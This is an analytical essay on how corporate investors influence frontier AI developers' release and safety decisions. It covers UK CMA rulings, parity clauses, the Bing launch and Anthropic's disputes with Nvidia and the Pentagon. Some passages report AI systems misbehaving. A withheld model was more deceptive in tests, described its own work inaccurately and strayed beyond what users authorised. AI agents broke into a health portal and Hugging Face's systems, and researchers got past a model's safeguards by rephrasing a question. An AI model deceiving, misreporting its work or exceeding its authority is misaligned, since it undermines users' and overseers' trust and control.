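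The memo establishes a motive but doesn't show that Microsoft acted on it. It also leaves out part of the motive. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from selling it cloud services. Such income is part of the investor's side profit in the earlier example of a month's delay.

There is more direct evidence that Microsoft's money affected OpenAI's priorities. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people there mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to meet this target to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing team and building up its business with large companies.

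Murati was repeating what Altman had told her, and a chief executive may exaggerate an investor's demands to motivate staff. Still, this is one of the clearest documented cases of a strategic investor's funding changing what an AI developer focused on. The target was only 1% of the possible investment, so Microsoft presumably wanted evidence that customers would pay, not the revenue itself. The published testimony doesn't establish whether OpenAI took people or computing power away from safety work to meet the target.

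In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella by text when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella replied that "sooner is best", and a paid version appeared about two weeks later. Nadella was asking for speed, but only mildly and in answer to Altman's question. Altman said OpenAI was already in a hurry because it had run out of capacity. Charging for a product that millions already used also carried much less risk than releasing a more capable model.

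Microsoft had a more formal power over changes to OpenAI's structure. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in the company's structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the partnership's money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto.

Microsoft's veto became valuable in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. An investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. A Microsoft executive testified that the company's approval rights covered the change, so Microsoft could have blocked both the new structure and SoftBank's money. The companies then negotiated Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. The companies settled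 on a 32.5% stake, which fell to about 27% after SoftBank invested.

Many investors have a veto of this kind, mainly to stop a company from rewriting the terms of their investment. But the veto can give an investor much more influence when the company urgently needs the investor's approval. Microsoft could not have used its veto to overrule a decision to delay a model. It could in theory have asked for faster releases in return for its approval, but these records contain no evidence that it did.

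### What the trial decided

Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

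The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity, and it never considered whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against undue influence by Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal, though Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested this would be difficult.

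The testimony is still useful because the witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge it. It is much less informative about OpenAI's present structure. Gonzalez Rogers restricted questions about the 2025 reorganisation, which took place after Musk sued, and disallowed most questions about the role the attorneys general of California and Delaware played in it.

### Britain's test of material influence

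Competition regulators usually examine mergers, but British law also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) review smaller investments. The law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where an investor can determine a company's policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, where an investor can significantly affect that policy but not determine it.

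"Policy" here means the company's strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. Material influence can come from votes, board seats, loans or supply contracts. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids some strategies because it expects conflict with the investor. The test can therefore cover an investor that never gives instructions, if the CMA finds evidence of the investor's effect on policy.

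The CMA can act only if an investor gains one of these levels of control or moves up from one to another. The developer must also have UK sales of more than £70 million (under the rules that applied in 2024), or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. The CMA must usually act within four months of the deal becoming public. If a deal meets these conditions, the CMA can examine whether it substantially reduces competition.

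| Investor and developer | Date of decision | Material influence? | Why the CMA didn't go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Tiny stake and no dependence on Microsoft |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Too little business in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No votes or board seat, and several other suppliers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Influence had not become control |

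In the simplest deal, Microsoft put €15 million into Mistral bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA also considered whether Mistral depended on Microsoft's computing power or its marketplace. A contract can create such dependence by tying a developer to one supplier or requiring the supplier's consent to commercial decisions. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its models through several other companies.

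Google's investment in Anthropic was much larger and gave it the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Google got a version of this right in October 2022, but the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google was unlikely to gain material influence from consultation alone, partly because other investors had similar rights and might want different things.

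The CMA then checked how the relationship worked in practice and found that Google and Anthropic were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters such as running Claude on Google's computers. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial decisions. This is probably the best available evidence of a strategic investor holding a right without using it to direct an AI developer.

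It is also two years old, and both Google's investment and Anthropic's spending commitments to Google have since grown more than tenfold. Other investors are a weaker safeguard when they want the same thing as Google, such as a faster release.

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the companies' combined share of any market was below 25%. Amazon had consultation rights like Google's. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, it was also entitled to early notice of any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer.

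### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA went furthest in its investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI, which it opened in December 2023 because Altman's return suggested that Microsoft might have moved from influence to control. Microsoft admitted during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The CMA had decided not to investigate Microsoft's first investment, when OpenAI had no products on sale in Britain, and by 2023 it was too late to do so.

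The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI with computing power, which gave it another way to apply pressure and had affected OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other cloud providers. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration never happened, but the published text doesn't show whether Microsoft was the reason.

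OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, obtaining computing power elsewhere and selling a business version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's existing customers. The CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. A contract change in January 2025, two months before the decision, helped Microsoft's case by making OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

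OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence, and said it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024, it told the CMA about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", and later gave examples of Microsoft using its potential levers. The published decision redacts most of these.

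Both accounts may have been self-serving. OpenAI had reason to look independent when the inquiry began, and reason to complain about Microsoft once the two companies were renegotiating their contract. Weber and Levesque's *Cloud service-AI partnerships* cites a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour to put pressure on it. A developer can therefore use regulators as a defence against its investor, which gives it some independence that doesn't appear in its charter.

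The digital rights group Foxglove said the decision to drop the Microsoft–OpenAI probe showed that the CMA had been "defanged" by the government's demand that regulators help economic growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. Joel Bamford, who signed all four decisions for the CMA, warned that this one concerned only the regulator's jurisdiction and was not a clean bill of health, ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported. European Union regulators had also seen no need for a formal investigation, because the deal fell short of a takeover, according to Fortune (2024).

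### American regulators

American law requires companies to notify the government of many large deals, but these investments in OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the requirement. Weber and Levesque explain that Microsoft did not report its investment in OpenAI because it didn't amount to control and because OpenAI, as a nonprofit, was exempt. Google and Amazon bought convertible notes from Anthropic, which companies don't have to report until the notes convert into shares.

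Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it began its inquiry into the partnerships. She blamed the government's "hands-off" approach in the late 1990s for today's concentrated technology industry and promised to examine AI more strictly. FTC staff published the resulting report three days before Donald Trump returned to office, and Khan announced her resignation on his first day. Weber and Levesque think the FTC is unlikely to act against the partnerships if that could slow AI development.

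In November 2024, after a court had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the US Justice Department proposed that Google be required to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm its ability to compete. In March 2025, the department dropped the demand, citing possible unintended consequences, and proposed instead that Google give notice of future AI investments.

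Selling Google's stake might not have made Anthropic safer, because a fund that bought it would have lacked Google's competitive reason to welcome delays.

After Anthropic listed its shares, criticism of its investors continued outside government. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) covers Anthropic's ties to large technology companies and what concentrated corporate power could mean for jobs and retirement savings. It mainly warns that a downturn could hurt even people who own no AI shares. That risk gives regulators a reason to examine these investments that is separate from the danger of the models themselves.

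### Why a cleared deal can still affect safety

A competition regulator asks whether a deal will leave customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. If a developer cut its testing to release a model a month early in return for cheaper computing power, as in the earlier example, customers would get the model sooner at the same price, and rivals could still sell theirs. The regulator might find nothing wrong even if the shorter testing had made a serious accident more likely.

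Competition regulators could even be more suspicious of an investor that asked for a delay. If Google persuaded Anthropic to hold back a Claude model, they might reasonably suspect that Google was protecting Gemini. Google would then need to show that the danger was real, and it might keep quiet about a genuine concern instead.

The CMA also reached no conclusion about the effects of any of these deals, even on competition, because it found that it had no jurisdiction over them. Its evidence about influence is still relevant to safety, because an investor that can affect a developer's commercial strategy can probably also affect how much time the developer allows for testing. But the CMA was looking for control over products, customers and suppliers, and had no reason to search the companies' documents for arguments about test results.

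The attorneys general of California and Delaware were able to obtain safety terms when they reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation because OpenAI was a charity with a public mission to protect. Anthropic was never a charity, so the attorneys general had no similar opportunity to negotiate over its investors.

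## Release decisions in which an investor had a stake

An investor can influence a release without taking part in the decision if its contract already settles where a new model goes on sale first. The FTC found that at least one partnership effectively had a parity clause, under which the developer couldn't release a new model itself before launching it on the investor's cloud or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers.

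The FTC didn't name the partnership, but it quoted one cloud provider's list of the kinds of parity it had sought, including features, support, terms of service, prices and marketing. The provider described the simultaneous release of models and updates as the "core ask", so it seems to have cared most about timing.

OpenAI has a similar obligation to launch its products first on Microsoft's cloud, under the April 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

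### What a parity clause does to a small trial

A developer may want to give a new model to a few hundred customers, watch what they do with it, and then release it to everyone. Suppose the trial takes two weeks and the investor needs three weeks to get the model ready on its cloud. Without a parity clause, the developer can run the trial on its own service during those three weeks. If there is a clause and it covers trials, the developer can't start the trial until the model is ready on the investor's cloud.

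| | Trial starts | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| No parity clause | Day 0 | Day 21 |
| Parity clause, developer keeps the trial | Day 21 | Day 35 |
| Parity clause, developer drops the trial | Never | Day 21 |

The clause therefore makes the developer lose two weeks of sales to run a trial that would otherwise cause no delay. Using the figures from the earlier example of a month's delay, those two weeks would cost the developer about $50 million, and an accident would cost it $10 billion. The trial is then worth running only if it cuts the risk of an accident by more than half a percentage point, whereas almost any reduction would be enough without the clause.

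The developer might avoid this problem by asking the investor for an exception, or by arguing that a trial with selected customers isn't a release. Whether that argument works depends on the wording of the contract, which the FTC didn't publish. In its account of the clause, the FTC doesn't mention any developer dropping a trial, so this harm is only a possibility.

The clause could also make a release safer. During the three weeks of preparation, the cloud provider's engineers can test the model, build filters and consider which of their customers might misuse it. They may find a weakness the developer missed. Parity on updates also helps, because a developer that fixes a dangerous fault on its own service must offer the fix to the cloud's customers at the same time.

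A second company's tests are still a poor substitute for a trial with customers, who do things that engineers don't think of. The rule against keeping a better version could also be a problem if the developer wanted to offer a model's most dangerous abilities only on its own service, where it could watch users closely.

A parity clause doesn't oblige a developer to release a model, because withholding it from both platforms also satisfies the clause. The clause affects how a developer stages a release much more than whether the release happens.

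### The joint safety board and the test in India

An investor with a licence to a developer's models can also release them in its own products. To prepare for this, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product, partly to discover what the model could do. By then, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

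The board gave Microsoft a formal role in judging the safety of OpenAI's models, and gave OpenAI a role in judging how Microsoft used them. But the board could prevent a hasty release only if both companies waited for its approval.

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine without users' knowledge or the joint board's clearance, and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation behind this account, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

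In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* separately reported that Microsoft had been publicly testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in India the previous November, and that it already had faults like those users later found in Bing. This doesn't establish what the safety board knew. Windows Central later covered a report that Altman had failed to share news of the test, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't settle this either, because the review could have happened after the test.

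If *The New Yorker* is right, this is the clearest known case of a strategic investor rejecting an AI developer's advice to be more careful. OpenAI gave the cautious advice and Microsoft went ahead with its own product, so it didn't make OpenAI itself less careful. OpenAI's charter couldn't have prevented Microsoft's decision, since OpenAI's directors had no authority over Bing, but a licence could have if it had let OpenAI withhold the model until the board approved.

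OpenAI may also have been reluctant to press the point. According to GeekWire, OpenAI and Microsoft had been negotiating since the summer of 2022 over what became Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI had good reason to avoid a public argument in November if it hoped to receive the money in January, but nobody has published evidence that this affected its response.

### Bing's public launch

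Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) later said Bing ran on several technologies, including GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release to its own customers until March. People outside the two companies therefore first used OpenAI's most capable model through its investor's search engine.

OpenAI warned Microsoft against launching Bing Chat unfinished, according to a report repeated in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Within a week of the launch, people testing Bing found that it responded badly in long conversations. Microsoft then limited them to five messages per conversation and 50 a day.

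The faults and the limits are well established, but the warning is less certain because the accounts of it are second-hand and the people who described it may have wanted OpenAI to look careful. According to a news agency's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Lokmat Times, only a few teams at Microsoft could see the model's code and its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Most of Microsoft's staff therefore knew less than OpenAI about how the model worked, which was a reason to take a warning seriously.

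Unlike an ordinary shareholder, Microsoft wanted speed for the sake of its own product, Bing, which competed with Google's search engine. A month's delay would have shortened its head start by a month. OpenAI would have lost much less from a delay, and its name would still have been attached to a chatbot that behaved badly. In the terms of the earlier example, Microsoft's side profit from an early release was probably large compared with what it expected to lose in an accident.

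A small trial makes a release safer only if someone with the power to delay the release pays attention to the results. The test in India had revealed similar faults about three months before the public launch, but Microsoft limited conversations only after the launch. It may not have noticed the complaints, or it may have thought the faults were tolerable in a preview.

### Releases without a review

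OpenAI's own leaders also released products without full oversight, though the investor's part in this is much less clear. GeekWire reports that two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out about ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview based on existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

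Microsoft isn't known to have asked OpenAI to launch ChatGPT. The FTC notes that one person served on both companies' boards for more than three years, including when ChatGPT launched. But a shared director can do little to speed up or slow down a release that the board hasn't heard about.

A later dispute concerned whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. A trial report reposted by SarkariForms says McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo's launch and had misrepresented the OpenAI legal department's position.

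Piedmont Exedra reported that Elon Musk's lawyer, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer put this to an expert on nonprofit organisations as a hypothetical, and the expert said that a board couldn't accept such conduct. The expert didn't know whether the allegation was true.

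Murati's evidence deserves the most weight because she ran much of OpenAI's technical work and supported Altman's return after the board dismissed him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her complaint that Altman said "completely the opposite" to different people. KTVU's *Live updates* noted that OpenAI's lawyers rejected Musk's allegations. The court never decided whether GPT-4 Turbo should have had a review.

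Nothing in this testimony shows that Microsoft asked OpenAI to skip the review. Because the board was joint, skipping its review would have deprived Microsoft of its own chance to examine the model. Microsoft's involvement may therefore have created a safeguard that Altman found inconvenient. However, Altman did want to please Microsoft. In February 2021, while negotiating an earlier investment, he told its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". A chief executive with that aim may rush a release even if the investor doesn't ask for it.

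### Investors' early access to restricted models

In 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a group of partners that included some of its investors. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's later decision to give businesses early access to a model so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. This sort of release could help the investors protect their own systems and learn how capable a competitor's model was.

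Amazon, Google and Microsoft run computer systems that huge numbers of other organisations depend on, so Anthropic had good reason to give them access whether or not they owned shares. Their access alone is therefore not evidence of favouritism. It would look more like favouritism if Anthropic had turned away an equally important company that had never invested.

Early access could change how long an investor wants the restrictions to last. The investor in the earlier example would lose $2 billion of its own in an accident, so it prefers to wait if another month would cut the risk by more than 2.1 percentage points. If it used its early access to repair its systems, so that an accident would cost it only $500 million, it would prefer to wait only if another month would cut the risk by more than 3.75 points.

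The investor is now safer, so it has less reason than before to support a delay for the sake of other companies, which may still have the same weaknesses. A developer that gives investors access first should therefore be wary of their advice about when to give it to everyone else. No one has documented an investor giving Anthropic such advice about Mythos.

Amazon seems to have had the opposite effect on another Anthropic model, Fable. Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and got information about software vulnerabilities from it just by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and an export control followed. Some reports suggested that they had told Anthropic first.

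Fortune gives two explanations, and both could be true. Amazon's researchers may have been alarmed and wanted the government to know, or Amazon may have wanted to hold back a rival. Amazon stood to gain customers from restrictions on Fable, but also to lose money as a shareholder and reseller. Safety would be more believable as the main motive if Amazon had been equally quick to report flaws in its own models.

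The finding may have been useful whatever the motive, because if Amazon's researchers could get round Fable's safeguards by rephrasing a question, criminals could too. The episode is also a reason to value investors' testing before a release, when the developer can still fix problems quietly. But a developer may be less willing to share an unfinished model with an investor it expects to go to the White House.

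### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's best-known decisions to hold back models came in August and September 2026. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. Later that month, OpenAI paused some of its other work on models.

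OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI added protections and gave the model first to a limited set of organisations, with subscribers and software developers to follow within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud would also offer it. OpenAI's promise to launch products first on Microsoft's Azure evidently didn't rule out a staged release.

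OpenAI then took a more drastic step, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead of fixing this one for release.

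Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, mentions no investor, and the events she describes gave enough reason for caution without an investor's involvement. An OpenAI agent had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June, and in July OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman had also just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development.

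The lack of reporting about investors is weak evidence that they played no part, since Microsoft can raise concerns in its regular meetings with OpenAI. But reporters do sometimes learn of investors' views. Business Today (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report from March that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved an erotic chatbot after employees and investors worried that it could encourage emotional dependence and expose children to explicit material. These investors favored caution, but the report didn't name them, and they may have been ordinary funds rather than corporate investors. OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects at the time.

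OpenAI's investors may not have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra released, so its cancellation does not prove that the company is independent of them. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), and another serious incident could have spoiled the sale. SoftBank had particular reason to fear a sudden fall in the value of its OpenAI shares because it had borrowed against them.

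The cancellation also cost OpenAI less than it appeared to, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and lost only the additional sales that a better version would have brought. Suppose GPT-6 Astra earned $2 billion a month and the new version would have earned $2.2 billion. Cancelling the new version would then cost $200 million a month, a tenth of the cost of withdrawing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's independence would face a harder test if a model that already provided most of its income turned out to be dangerous.

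### Developers that own their cloud

Google doesn't need a parity clause with Google DeepMind, because one chief executive can decide when a Gemini model reaches both Google's own products and its cloud customers. The cloud division still wants new models to sell, and the people who test them may want more time. If they disagree, a regulator has no contract between separate companies to read, and the public may never find out. OpenAI's disagreement with Microsoft over Bing became known partly because two companies were involved.

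A developer with a strategic investor may rush a release for reasons unrelated to the investor. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an example. The Sun Journal carried a report in which three unnamed people said members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a party before the testing began. The report attributes the pressure to the leaders' deadline and doesn't mention a demand from Microsoft.

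If Google hurried its releases just as much, competition between developers would be a more likely cause than outside investors. If Google were consistently slower, that might suggest investors have an effect, but Google can also better afford to wait because its advertising business is profitable. An outsider would need to know both how long each model was tested and how much testing it needed. Three weeks of testing could be plenty for a minor update but far too little for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

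### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what a developer would have released without its investor. Without Microsoft, GPT-4 would not have been in Bing in February 2023, but OpenAI might also have lacked the computing power to train GPT-4 by then, or might have taken money from Google and made a similar search deal. Any estimate of Microsoft's effect on safety therefore depends on which alternative is assumed, as well as on the facts of the Bing launch.

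A contract change could provide a better comparison. OpenAI's terms with Microsoft loosened in April 2026, so one could check whether OpenAI ran more small trials afterward. It released GPT-6 Astra in stages that September, but the model was also its first at the Critical level and came soon after the Hugging Face attack. Either fact could explain the staged release.

Internal records would better show whether an investor influenced a release. Suppose a developer planned to release a model on 1 June, an investor's executive called on 10 May, and the next day the developer moved the date to 20 May. If the safety team's results hadn't changed in between, the call would be the most likely explanation. The published records include nothing this precise about a frontier model. The closest is Nadella's advice to charge for ChatGPT "sooner", which concerned a product already in use.

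The cases that have become public are probably also unusual. Journalists and lawyers look for disputes, so they are more likely to find an investor that ignored a warning than one that quietly agreed to wait. They are also unlikely to find a developer that chose an early release date because it knew its investor would want one.

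## Safety commitments and public positions that cost investors money

An investor's influence is easier to see when a developer takes a public position that costs the investor money. Outsiders can compare what the developer argued for before and after the investment, and often see how the investor responded. Anthropic has taken two such positions. It has campaigned against selling advanced AI chips to China, where its investor Nvidia wants to sell them. It also refused to let the US military use Claude without limits, although its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all large military contractors.

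### Chip exports to China

In April 2025 Anthropic supported the "diffusion rule", a Biden administration regulation that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. It asked the government to tighten parts of the rule and spend more on enforcement. It also mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales". That June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI.

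Five months later, on 18 November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic did not soften its position afterwards. In December the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang dismissed the comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April. Nvidia nevertheless bought more Anthropic shares in the November placement.

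So Nvidia's investment didn't stop Anthropic from speaking out on a subject that matters a great deal to Nvidia. In 2025 Huang estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. If Anthropic had helped to keep Nvidia out of that market, Nvidia could have lost sales each year worth several times its $10 billion investment.

But Anthropic mostly failed to persuade the government. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and then allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia had little reason to press Anthropic hard while government policy was moving in Nvidia's favor. Anthropic was also less vulnerable to retaliation from Nvidia because it could run Claude on competing chips from Google and Amazon.

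Anthropic's support for export controls also costs it less than it costs Nvidia. Export controls slow Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, so the company might support the controls for commercial reasons even if it had no concern about safety. The dispute is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is independent of Nvidia than that it is willing to lose money for safety.

### The Pentagon's demand

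The second dispute, with the Pentagon, cost Anthropic more. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

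President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "supply chain risk", meaning that the department considered relying on the product a danger to national security. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

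The dispute threatened Anthropic's investors directly for a few days. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between their military contracts and a company they had funded and supplied. The formal order was much narrower and let them keep working with Anthropic on anything unrelated to the Pentagon.

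| Investor | In public | In court | Reportedly in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Kept offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon | No known brief of its own | Chief executive Andy Jassy discussed the dispute with Amodei |
| Google | Kept offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon | No known brief of its own, though some of its AI staff supported Anthropic in a personal capacity | No known account |
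| Microsoft | Kept offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon | Filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the order | No known account |
| Nvidia | Huang hoped for a settlement but said failure wouldn't be the end of the world | No known brief of its own | No known account |

Microsoft did the most to help. In its brief of 10 March, it warned that enforcing the order immediately would disrupt contractors whose products include Claude. It also agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. Microsoft had commercial reasons to help because it sells Claude inside its own products, but it could have avoided annoying one of its largest customers by staying silent.

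The account of Amazon's private role comes from an early March Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. It said some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the dispute, partly through their contacts in the administration. An investor could want a quick settlement without wanting Anthropic to give in, and no published account seems to show any of the four companies asking Anthropic to drop either limit. Amazon invested another $5 billion in April, so it evidently didn't consider the refusal a reason to withdraw.

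Trade associations also objected on behalf of the wider industry. After Anthropic lost an appeal in September, CCIA criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Amazon and Google belong to CCIA, which let them oppose the Pentagon's position without putting their names on the criticism.

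### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won the first case in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation. The judge also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

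Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude even though Anthropic won in California.

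On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

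Neither side has backed down, and Anthropic still has both limits. It warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the California court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars.

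The damage seems to have been smaller than Rao feared. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second, and Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to stronger competition from other models. So the investors supported, or at least tolerated, a position that turned out to cost them little. They might have responded differently if Hegseth had carried out his original threat and Amazon had stood to lose its own military contracts.

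Anthropic's refusal also covered only two uses. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI developers' safety practices, criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". They cited a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. A developer can defend a limit at considerable cost and still accept other work that many people consider dangerous.

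### Changes to written safety commitments

Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon protected two rules about how customers use Claude. A promise to stop building more capable models could cost investors far more, because it would limit what Anthropic could sell to all its customers. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December.

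Both companies have since made some parts of these documents stricter and other parts looser.

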